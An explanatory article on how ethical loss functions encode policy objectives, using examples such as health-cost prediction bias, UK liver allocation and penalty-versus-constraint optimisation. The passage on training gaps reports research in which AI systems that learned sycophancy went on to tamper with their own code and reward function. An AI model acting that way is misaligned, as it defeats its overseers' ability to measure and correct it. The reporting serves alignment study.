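# Ethical loss functions for policy objectives: how they are built and what they leave out

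## What an ethical loss is

An ethical loss is a number that grows as a computer system's behaviour departs from an ethical requirement. The requirement comes from a stated policy, which may be a statute, a public agency's goal, an ethics committee's recommendations, or a developer's rules for its own model. Engineers want such a number because most current AI systems acquire their behaviour through optimisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the system to make some quantity smaller or larger. A requirement directly affects the result only if it is part of that quantity.

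### Losses, rewards and weights

A loss function compares a system's output with the output it should have produced and returns a number for the difference. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) explains that, for a program that labels photographs, the loss shows how close the program came to the correct label on a single photograph, and that some writers reserve "cost function" for the average over the whole dataset. Training reduces an objective function, usually an average of that kind, as a stand-in for the correct labels the designers care about. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that different loss functions may correspond to different goals, and that a safety-related component may need one that penalises harmful errors.

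Ethics can enter a loss function through a weight, which sets how much one kind of error counts relative to another. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a program that reads chest X-rays for pneumonia. A false alarm inconveniences the patient, whereas a missed case may be fatal. Suppose that, according to medical ethics, a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The loss is then 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a missed case and 0 for a correct reading.

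The correct answer is rarely certain, so the program compares the expected loss of each possible report, which is the sum of the loss for each outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. For an X-ray with a 5% chance of pneumonia, a report of "clear" has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, and a report of "pneumonia" has one of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The program should therefore report pneumonia even though the patient is probably healthy. Reporting pneumonia has the lower expected loss whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1%.

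Reinforcement learning uses rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed. An agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, tries actions, receives rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Autor and colleagues note that a utility to maximise and a cost to minimise can express the same preferences, and much of the work on ethical losses uses the term "ethical rewards".

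Reinforcement learning also uses the word "policy" in a different sense from government. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, give the field's usual definition of a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. A transport ministry's policy is a goal or a rule in words. An agent's "optimal policy" may therefore carry out a terrible public policy perfectly. Here "policy" always has the ministry's sense. A policy objective is the goal or rule that a public body, an organisation or a developer states for a system, and a decision rule is the agent's mapping from situations to actions.

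### Two definitions

The commoner definition makes the ethical loss an added term. A system already has a task loss, the number it minimises for its ordinary job, such as prediction error or travel time. The designer adds a second number:

total loss = task loss + weight × ethical loss

The weight on the ethical term sets how much the other objectives can worsen in exchange for a given ethical improvement. At zero the ethical term has no effect, and at a very high weight it determines almost the whole result.

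*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) gives a clear example of an ethical loss. Its agents play Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources and staying alive, and the game's own score is the task reward. A detector checks every step for violations and deducts 10 points when it finds one. In one version of the game, a violation is killing a harmless creature such as a cow, which is easy food, though the agent could grow plants instead. In another, each unit of wood the agent cuts beyond eight in an episode is a violation. One of the training methods multiplied the penalty by weights from 0.1 to 10, so the penalty for killing a cow ranged from 1 to 100 points.

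*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), on autonomous vehicles, adds up three terms. The first covers hard safety constraints and has a weight of 0.3. The second is learned from human annotators' preferences and has a weight of 0.7. The third encodes an explicit moral philosophy, with one penalty proportional to expected casualties and another for deliberately swerving through a pedestrian to reduce casualties elsewhere. Its weight is zero unless someone switches it on, so by default most of the car's ethics comes from the annotators' preferences.

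"Ethical loss" is not a standard term, and similar constructions have many names. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) uses the term "ethics shaping". In *A non-discriminatory approach to ethical deep learning*, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2020) call their method a "regularization strategy", in which one part of a neural network is trained to hide information such as ethnicity so that the rest cannot use it. *Actionable Ethics through Neural Learning* derives loss functions from ethical principles and optimises them jointly with the task of making lending decisions. Vishwanath and Slavkovik (2025) report in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* that people often use the names of these two fields interchangeably, although machine ethics tries to embed ethical theories in machines and AI alignment tries to make machines behave as people intend.

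The other definition measures a shortfall. Give every available option a value by the lights of the policy objective, find the best one, and subtract:

ethical loss = value of the best available option − value of the option that the system chose

Decision theorists call this shortfall regret. It is measured against the best available option, so at least one option always has a shortfall of zero, even when every option is bad. A driver who cannot avoid a collision has no shortfall if she picks the least harmful one, whereas a count of violations would still be one. The loss also depends on which options are available. Adding an option better than all the others raises the loss of every existing option, even though nobody has behaved worse.

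*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) comes close to this idea without subtracting values. It scores each whole plan by its "non-acceptability", the probability that the plan leads to an outcome for which a moral theory would have favoured a different plan. Its method chooses the plan with the lowest score. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) proposes adding a term to an existing loss. Its "shortfall" is a word from the study of financial risk that means an average over the worst cases, not the difference between the best option and the chosen one.

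### A worked example

Suppose a city transport agency states that its policy objective is for ambulances to reach patients sooner. Its planners score two road schemes by that objective, giving scheme A 100 and scheme B 80. Under the shortfall definition, A's loss is 0 and B's is 100 − 80 = 20, so a system that minimises the loss picks A.

Suppose that scheme A also sends heavy traffic past a housing estate, where the noise and fumes do harm worth 50 in the same unit. The example assumes that a single unit can measure both, though whether it can is a hard question. The policy objective leaves out the estate. When the harm is counted, A is worth 100 − 50 = 50, while B is still worth 80. The true losses are therefore 30 for A and 0 for B, but the computed losses are 0 and 20. The computed loss ranks the schemes in the wrong order, and the error can't be detected from the arithmetic.

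Omitted harm changes the choice between two schemes only if one causes enough more of it than the other. A leads B by 20 under the stated objective, so if both did 50 of unmentioned damage, A would still lead by 20. B would come out ahead only if A did over 20 more unmentioned harm than B. When the lead is smaller, a smaller difference in omitted harm can reverse the ranking.

A heavier ethical weight does not help. If the ethical term in the sum is the shortfall, the task loss is construction cost, and A costs 10 more than B, then the total loss is 10 for A and 20 × weight for B. With a weight below 0.5, the system picks B because it costs less, which happens to spare the estate. With a weight above 0.5, it picks A, which does not.

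Omissions like this are routine. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists side effects as a standard specification problem, because an agent has no incentive to reduce effects unrelated to its main objectives, even irreversible ones. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* adds that designers can hardly predict how a system will affect neighbouring environments, so the reward function will not account for the harm from those effects. It proposes documenting how the agent and its surroundings change over time.

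A loss can also mislead when it leaves nothing out, because the values are themselves an input. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem by Abel and colleagues in which an agent does not know whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. The agent may ask a companion first. Baking earns a reward of 1 if cake is the right answer, killing earns 3 if death is, and the best decision rule is to ask and then act on the reply. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that if the reward is the moral standard, killing three people is morally right when death is the right answer. The calculation has no errors, but an ethical loss only measures distance from a standard that someone has put in, which is not evidence that the standard is right.

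### From purpose to behaviour

An ethical loss comes partway through a chain that begins with a purpose, often an unwritten one. Here, the agency exists so that people in the city can get about safely and live decently. Officials turn that purpose into a stated objective, faster ambulances, and the housing estate was left out when somebody wrote that objective down. Engineers turn the objective into a computed loss, perhaps the average journey time in a traffic simulator. Training then turns the loss into behaviour.

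The stated objective does not fully capture the purpose. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes such gaps to human preferences, which nobody can write out in full because they are vague, vary with context and leave many edge cases implicit.

There is a measurement gap between the stated objective and the computed loss. For example, the average journey time in the simulator may fall while ambulances to one outlying district get slower. Whether that satisfies "faster ambulances" depends on how the engineer has interpreted the objective, perhaps without noticing.

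Alignment researchers usually treat drafting and measurement as one problem. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), following Ortega and Maini, distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer intended) from the design specification (what the designer implemented). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) introduced the term "outer alignment" for the task of matching the loss to the intended goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "specification gaming" for the misbehaviour that a flawed specification produces. For public policy, it helps to separate drafting from measurement because different people have to fix them. An engineer with a perfect measure of ambulance times would still have recommended scheme A, because the objective left out the estate, and only the agency, or whoever instructs it, can add it.

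There is a learning gap between the computed loss and the system's behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls one form of it the "inner alignment" problem, in which a trained system may come to pursue an objective that differs from the loss. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) studies systems that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal, which can do more damage than plain failure. This happens because several goals can fit the training data equally well. If every ambulance in the simulator used the ring road, a controller that had learned to keep the ring road clear would score as well as one that had learned to speed up ambulances. The two controllers would behave differently once an ambulance took another route.

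Training can also fall short when the loss has the correct weights. Autor and colleagues found that putting these weights into the loss made their X-ray classifier worse, by the weighted measure itself, than training without them and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Small-scale gaming can also lead to more serious gaming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites an experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained AI systems in settings where they could game the objective in small ways, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The systems occasionally went on to tamper with their own code and change their reward function.

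### What builders have done

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) systematically reviewed work published before 4 January 2024. They searched seven databases for "reinforcement learning" together with a phrase such as "machine ethics" or "value alignment", and got 605 hits. The number of papers left after filtering is unclear, because the introduction gives 62 and the methods section gives 48. The review lists 22 works that changed the reward function to obtain ethical behaviour and eight that changed the decision rule, including three that changed both.

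Many designers added a reward for ethical behaviour alongside the one for profit or efficiency, which is the added-term definition with its sign reversed. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. The same team devised a "public civility game", in which rubbish blocks an agent's path and the agent must learn to put it in a bin rather than throw it at other agents. Other designers treated ethics as a constraint, so good conduct earned no reward, and some designs penalised bad conduct. Others put several agents into one world and defined ethical behaviour as whatever most benefits the group. Examples include foraging games where agents can share or steal food, and the distribution of water among communities. Such a design may need no separate ethical term, because the ethical judgement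 is already made in choosing whose benefit to include in the total.

The review is less informative about which moral theories builders favour, because most papers stated none and Vishwanath and colleagues had to infer one. They classed a paper as deontological, meaning concerned with duties and rules, if it encoded norms, and as consequentialist, meaning concerned with outcomes, if it mentioned no such rules. About a dozen works fell under each heading, but that balance may reflect the sorting rule as much as the builders' convictions. The test settings were mostly small games, and research teams seldom shared them. Builders therefore tended to compare an ethical agent with an easy baseline, an agent that had no ethics.

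Most of the algorithms also came with no account of who had decided what was right and wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to serve a policy objective, because without a stated requirement, a critic cannot tell whether the requirement is bad or a good requirement has been measured badly. Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to report their ethical assumptions openly. They regard it as settled that multi-objective and constrained methods can produce a good deal of ethical behaviour, and want the field to work instead on how to represent ethics in those objectives and constraints.

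## Turning a policy objective into something measurable

A policy objective such as "give extra help to the sickest patients" has to be expressed in numbers before a system can minimise a loss. Someone has to choose whose objective it is, which outcome represents the goal, which people count, what period to measure, and what baseline to compare against. Engineers can make most of these choices without noticing, because a dataset usually already contains an outcome, a population and a range of dates.

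### Whose objective

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues the goals of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned if it pursues the goals of society at large and takes into account the welfare of everybody it affects. Their example is a developer called Mark, whose recommendation model maximises engagement on a social network and also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed because he never wanted polarisation, direct alignment has failed, since he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is one of social alignment.

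The two versions call for different remedies, even if the model and its loss are identical. If Mark is dismayed, he needs a better loss, but if he is indifferent, he needs a reason to change the one he has. Korinek and Balwit expect that reason to come from outside, through laws, social norms or markets.

Economists call the harm in the second version an externality, an effect on people who never agreed to it and get no compensation. Social alignment requires only that the balance of a system's good and bad effects is the one society would choose, so an aligned system can still have externalities. A public operator can fall short of this as easily as a company can. For example, scheme A achieved exactly what the transport agency wanted but harmed the people on the housing estate.

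The agency could replace its own objective with a social welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome for society, for instance by adding up everyone's utility. Korinek and Balwit treat this as an ideal that nobody can reach in practice, because there is no general way to turn many people's preferences into one consistent ranking. Majority votes among three options can put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method meeting a few mild conditions can produce inconsistent rankings of this sort, unless one person dictates the result.

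They fall back on a partial ordering. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but disagree about how B compares with C, and a system counts as socially aligned as long as it never contradicts what they do agree on. Larger groups are likely to agree on less. This is a problem for anyone building an ethical loss, because a loss gives every option a number and so ranks B against C as well. Where the public has no settled view, that ranking will usually reflect the operator's view.

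### Accuracy as a default

Often nobody picks an outcome with the public in mind, and engineers simply train a system to be right as often as possible. That looks neutral. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that it is already a social welfare function. They start from a common form of such functions:

welfare = average over people of (weight × utility)

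The utility is what a person gets out of the system's decisions, and the weight is how much the planner has decided that this person's utility counts. Accuracy is also an average over people:

accuracy = average over people of (1 if the prediction about them is correct, 0 if it is wrong)

The first formula becomes the second if every weight is 1 and each person's utility is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Minimising the error rate, which is 1 minus the accuracy, therefore maximises a welfare function in which people benefit only from correct predictions, and all benefit equally from them. A model of limited capacity can't be right about everybody, so Rosenfeld and Xu describe accuracy as a scarce resource that some people receive and others don't, depending on which model is chosen.

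They then let the value of a correct prediction differ from person to person, so the quantity to maximise becomes the average of value × correctness. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 to each of 80 people and 10 to each of 20 others. One model is right about all of the 80 and half of the 20, so its accuracy is 90% and its total value is 80 + 100 = 180. Another is right about 65 of the 80 and all of the 20, so its accuracy is lower, at 85%, but its total value is higher, at 65 + 200 = 265.

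This resembles the X-ray example, where a missed case counted 99 times as much as a false alarm. But that weight came from medical ethics, while here only the people concerned know their own values. Someone who wants an accurate prediction has a reason to exaggerate how much it matters to them, so a designer who just asks people for their values may get a misleading answer.

In many settings, people want something other than a correct prediction. Rosenfeld and Xu imagine a school that has money to help some students pass an exit exam and trains a model on past students to predict whom the help will work for. The students want to graduate, and the stakes are far higher for some than for others, but the model's accuracy doesn't reflect this.

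People who maximise accuracy may not believe in the welfare function it implies. The equivalence is algebraic, and designers can use it to identify which assumptions they need to defend. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge that the welfare approach also has drawbacks, since it requires someone to compare utility between people and someone to act as the planner.

### Cost in place of need

A deliberately chosen outcome can do worse than a default. For example, American health systems use commercial software to find candidates for care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

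Ideally the programme would go to the patients who would benefit most, but estimating benefit means working out how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developer trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs over the coming year. Both substitutions are reasonable. Sicker people cost more on average, insurance claims record costs well, and the programmes were partly meant to save money.

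Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they also had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were prompted to consider those who scored above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8.

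There was hardly any such gap in costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. The software therefore predicted costs well for both groups, as it was designed to, without using race as an input. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poverty, transport, and lower trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate Black patients' needs.

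A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. If Black patients see doctors less often, missed diagnoses would tend to make the gap in conditions look smaller than it is. The researchers also looked at laboratory results and vital signs, and found that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same risk score.

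To isolate the effect of the chosen outcome, the team trained three new predictors in the same way on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the patients each predictor placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
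| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors perform reasonably well on every outcome, so an engineer looking only at predictive performance would have little reason to prefer one over another. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last.

People usually quote a larger figure from this study. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The simulation uses patients' actual health, which isn't available when predictions are made, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what changing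 the outcome the algorithm predicts can achieve.

Human review narrowed the gap only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that the researchers would expect if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the outcome that the software predicted had a much larger effect. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the software instead predicted an index that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was an experiment, and the team was still developing a version for real use when it published.

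Whether cost was the wrong outcome to predict depends partly on whose objective it was. For an insurer that only wanted to find its most expensive future customers, predicting cost matched the objective directly. Even then the choice was questionable, because the evidence is that these programmes prevent medical crises without lowering overall costs. Predicting avoidable costs would have been closer to what the programmes do.

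### Who counts

An average over people gives zero weight to everyone outside the dataset. The health-cost software works from insurance claims, so it leaves out people without insurance. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that a population can also change in response to the system. Students whom the school selects may decline the help and leave places empty. When places are short, students will compete to look qualified, and those who do this best may not be the students the designers meant to help.

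In the United Kingdom's system for allocating donated livers, many decisions about who counts come before any calculation. Since March 2018, the National Liver Offering Scheme has offered livers to named patients across the country, mostly in order of their Transplant Benefit Score. The score applies to only part of the waiting list and, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025), only to livers donated after brain death. Livers donated after circulatory death still go to transplant centres, which choose the recipients. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, surgeons carried out 4,924 transplants with livers of the first type and 1,699 with livers of the second.

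Super-urgent patients have a separate category. Patients with less typical liver conditions, known as variant syndromes, don't compete on the score with everyone else. Instead, the scheme sends about 10% of the livers that reach the non-urgent list to this group at random. Somebody decided to give these patients a share and set its size, rather than deriving the 10% from a survival model.

### Over what period

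The Transplant Benefit Score combines two statistical models, one of how long a patient would survive on the waiting list and one of how long the same patient would survive after a transplant. The score is the difference:

benefit = predicted survival with the transplant − predicted survival without it

*National Liver Offering Scheme introduced*, a guide from the liver-disease charity PSC Support, explains that the inputs include a patient's age, time on the list and blood tests. Patients could instead have been ranked by need alone (how soon they would die without a transplant) or by utility alone (how long they would live with one). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports a simulation that compared ranking by need, utility and benefit with the old system, in which each transplant unit chose its own recipients. In the simulation, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the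 waiting list and maximised years of life across the population.

According to the same article, British policy is to judge an offering scheme by survival from the day a patient joins the list, not from the day of the operation. Counting from the operation would leave out everyone who died waiting, and a scheme could improve its figures by choosing healthier recipients.

The period also needs an end, and the liver score has attracted the most criticism for its choice of end. It counts survival only up to a limited horizon, which critics say works against younger patients. Suppose a patient of 25 would live 3 years without a transplant and 30 with one, and a patient of 60 would live 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 27 years and the older one 11. If the score stops counting after five years, both patients survive to the end of the window with a transplant, so the gains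 become 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4, and the older patient gets the liver. The younger patient would get priority only if the window were longer than 14 years.

With a short window, nearly every successful transplant gets the same credit, so a score meant to measure benefit ends up ranking patients mostly by need, meaning how soon each would die without a transplant.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, found that allocation shifted from younger to older patients after the score was introduced. Death rates evened out across the age range, and deaths on the waiting list fell in the short term. The change is an improvement if the aim is to prevent deaths on the list or to give patients of all ages the same chance of surviving. But the algorithm's aim was to maximise the years of life gained from transplants, and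 survival over a short horizon is a poor proxy for that.

A longer horizon wouldn't necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had transplants with patients who didn't. The average gain in survival was 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.67 for those aged 70 and over. The youngest patients gained less than the middle-aged, partly because they lived longer without a transplant. But these averages also count survival only up to a cut-off, so they may miss some of the years that young patients gain.

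Doctors and researchers were already arguing about the score in *The Lancet* in July 2023, when Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues (2023) published *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*, a reply to correspondence. The health service's fullest response was an evaluation by its own staff and advisers. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplantation did not worsen. They concluded that the scheme was meeting its objectives, and said that the service investigates signs that some patients may be at a disadvantage. The overall fall in deaths is a real achievement, but it doesn't resolve complaints about which patients get the livers.

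The service updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023 it set one factor, whether the patient was already in hospital, to zero for patients without cancer. The factor was statistically significant, so the service's committees were evidently willing to depart from the model's estimates. The scheme was still running in October 2025.

### Against what baseline

A measure of benefit depends on the baseline the designer subtracts. For the liver score, the baseline is a patient's predicted survival without a transplant, and that prediction depends on which past patients the statisticians use as a reference. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 paper for the service's liver advisers, describes an update to the score that produced unexpected results. After investigating, the advisers agreed to use patients who registered between 2013 and 2016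 as the reference, instead of those from the earliest year in the data. If care for waiting patients has improved since that early year, the old reference would underestimate current survival without a transplant and, other things being equal, overstate the benefit of operating.

Evaluations need a baseline too. The shortfall definition of an ethical loss compares a choice with the best available option, but public bodies more often compare a scheme with what came before it. In the years before the liver scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant puts the figure since then at 6% to 12%, depending on the year. This comparison attributes to the scheme the effects of everything else that has changed since 2018, including the pandemic, which suspended offers to named patients for more than three months in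 2020.

In another British case, the government used an algorithm to produce grades when the pandemic cancelled exams in 2020. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, describes the result in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* (2020). The algorithm took each school's past grades as the baseline and put most weight on matching them, so it marked down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly. It left out small classes because they had too few pupils for the statistics, so pupils in the small classes common at affluent private schools were not marked down in this way. The government abandoned the results after a few days of uproar.

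### What an explicit objective costs

The exam algorithm was meant to prevent grade inflation. Coyle notes that the government had not said so publicly beforehand, and that if it had, statisticians might have warned it of the consequences. No algorithm could have both kept each school's grades in line with its previous results and treated each pupil fairly.

Coyle and Weller (2020) argue in *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* that conflicts like this will keep surfacing. Someone has to specify what a machine-learning system optimises, so policy-makers who use one have to be more explicit about their objectives, and therefore about their values and political choices, including trade-offs that used to be implicit.

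This can make government harder, because many policies work only while their aims stay vague. Coyle gives the example of emergency loans for businesses during the pandemic. Officials could write eligibility rules without deciding whether to favour the firms with the most employees or the firms most likely to repay. To automate the decision, they would have to choose between saving jobs and maximising repayments, or give each a weight. Similarly, people who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines, but they might stop agreeing if they had to write down the loss function.

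The problem is smaller when everyone wants the same thing. A bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, and a doctor and her patient both want an accurate diagnosis. But most public policy involves competing interests, and Coyle regards compromise between them as part of a healthy democracy.

The reply is that people make trade-offs even when they don't state them, and that stating them lets others challenge them. Coyle reports this argument about bail decisions. Officials could instruct an algorithm to predict who will reoffend while releasing equal proportions of different groups. It might still do better than judges, and its aims would be public. How a judge balances safety and equality is much harder to inspect.

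The health-cost case supports this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues could show what was wrong, and reduce the bias by 84% in a trial, because the software had one written objective and they could see it. If doctors had been choosing patients with the same bias, there would have been no outcome variable to replace. But most outsiders never get that access, and an objective precise enough for a computer to apply can still be unclear to the people it affects. The exam algorithm became public only after it had produced the grades. Seven years after the liver scheme began, patient groups responding to a public review were still asking for the score to be peer reviewed and clearly explained. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) complains that the weight given to each variable is unclear.

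Even if the objective is published, Coyle and Weller expect that the public may have to debate its value judgements and weights. They think technical explanations will often work only when the organisation behind the system is trustworthy and accountable. Coyle adds that an algorithm with a published objective won't resolve the political conflict in policing and welfare, where many people already distrust the state.

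## Choosing between penalties, constraints and strict priorities

Once a policy objective has been expressed as a measurable harm, an engineer has to decide how that harm enters the optimisation. That choice determines whether a gain on the ordinary task can offset harm, and whether good results in some cases can offset bad results in others. Two teams that measure the same harm can therefore build systems that behave differently.

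The table lists six forms. "Return" is how well the system does its ordinary task, and "harm" is the ethical measurement. Both are for a single case, such as a journey, a patient or one episode of a game. The formulas describe rewards rather than losses.

| Form | What the system does | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | Maximises the average of (return − weight × harm) | Harms that a large enough benefit can justify |
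| Limit on average harm | Maximises average return while average harm ≤ limit | Totals that matter only in the long run, such as energy use |
| Limit in every case | Maximises average return while harm ≤ limit in each case | Harms to one person that good treatment of others can't undo |
| Strict priority with a threshold | Minimises harm above the threshold, then maximises return among the options left | Duties that outrank the task |
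| Curved penalty | Maximises the average of (return − weight × harm²), or uses another steepening curve | Harms that become disproportionately worse as they grow |
| Tail term | Maximises average return − weight × average harm in the worst cases | Rare disasters that an overall average hides |

### An option that no weight selects

Suppose a system has three options. Option A has a return of 10 and does 4 units of harm, B has a return of 6 and does 2, and C has a return of 4 and does none. A weighted penalty scores each option as return − weight × harm:

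| Weight | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | A or C |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | C |

The moderate option, B, beats the most harmful option, A, only if the weight on harm is above 2, and it beats the harmless option, C, only if the weight is below 1. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a designer who wants B cannot get it by adjusting the weight. As the weight rises past 1.5, the system switches directly from A to C.

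No penalty weight selects B because a weighted penalty can select only options on the outer edge of a graph of return against harm, and B lies below the straight line from A to C. At a harm of 2, that line passes through a return of 7. If B's return were 8, B would lie above the line, and any weight between 1 and 2 would select it.

The designer might instead set a limit of 2 on average harm. The system can then do better than B by alternating between A and C, which gives an average return of 7 and an average harm of 2. But half the cases then involve 4 units of harm, twice the limit. B is the best choice under an average limit only if the system has to make the same choice every time.

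A limit of 2 in every case rules out A, leaving B and C. B has the higher return, so the system chooses B. It would not choose B under either of the other two forms.

Whether alternating is acceptable depends on what the harm is. If A and C are two ways of running a power station and the harm is carbon dioxide, alternating is better, because the atmosphere responds to the total. If they are two ways of treating patients, the people who get A suffer more harm than the limit, and the people who get C can't compensate them.

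### Fixed weights and adjusting multipliers

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are often the wrong default in deep learning when a requirement is non-negotiable. They prove that the trouble with option B can also arise with a continuous range of options. In their example, a system picks an angle between 0° and 90°. The task loss is the cosine of the angle, and the constrained quantity, here the harm, is the sine. If harm is limited to 0.5, the best permitted angle is 30°, with a task loss of about 0.87. But the weighted sum, cosine + weight × sine, is always lowest at one end of the range. Any weight below 1 gives 90°, where harm is at its maximum, and any weight above 1 gives 0°, where harm is zero but task loss is at its maximum.

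Fixed weights do work in convex problems, roughly those where the curve of best trade-offs has no dents like the one at B. In these problems, some weight leads to the best solution within the limit, but designers still have to find that weight. Problems that involve neural networks are rarely convex.

Finding the right penalty weight can take several complete training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search took seven complete runs to get within one percentage point of the target. The weight has no meaning by itself because it depends on the units of the task loss and of the requirement. A weight that works for one network may also fail for another.

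The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, in which the weight changes during training. Engineers call the changing weight a multiplier. For a limit on average harm, the system maximises

average return − multiplier × (average harm − limit)

and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier:

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average harm − limit)

During training, the multiplier rises while the system is over the limit and falls while the system is under it, but never below zero. The designer therefore has to specify only the limit, not the weight.

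With options A, B and C and a harm limit of 2, the system starts with a multiplier of zero and picks A. A's harm of 4 is over the limit, so the multiplier rises until it passes 1.5 and C becomes the best choice. C's harm of 0 is under the limit, so the multiplier falls until A is best again. The system keeps alternating between A and C and never picks B. In their example, Ramirez and colleagues added a controller that damps the multiplier's swings, and the method settled on the correct angle at every limit they tested.

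They also trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. None of the fixed weights they tried hit the target. The Lagrangian method hit it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude, which suggests that its settings can be chosen with much less care.

*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how the multiplier keeps growing when an agent takes a long time to discover the behaviour that a constraint requires. Once the multiplier is very large, each update changes the agent so much that learning becomes unstable. The paper proposes rescaling the weights on the task and on all the constraints so that they add up to 1. One constraint can still dominate, but the updates stay bounded.

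The best argument for using a constraint in public policy may be that other people can check it. Raising a limit from 0 to 2 visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty's weight from 5 to 3 looks like tuning, even if it permits more harm. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a stated limit is a claim about the system that is either true or false, so outsiders can test and contest it. They accept that a system may meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. They also think penalties may be better for soft preferences, which have no particular level to meet.

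Their criticism doesn't apply to penalties on the excess over a limit. If the designer penalises only harm above 2, A scores 10 − 2 × weight, while B and C keep their full returns of 6 and 4. B then scores highest at any weight above 2. The designer has to calculate the excess separately in each case, because a system that alternates between A and C has no excess on average and would avoid the penalty. Such a penalty is easy to write but, like a constraint, it requires the designer to know how much harm the policy permits.

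### When a large enough weight works

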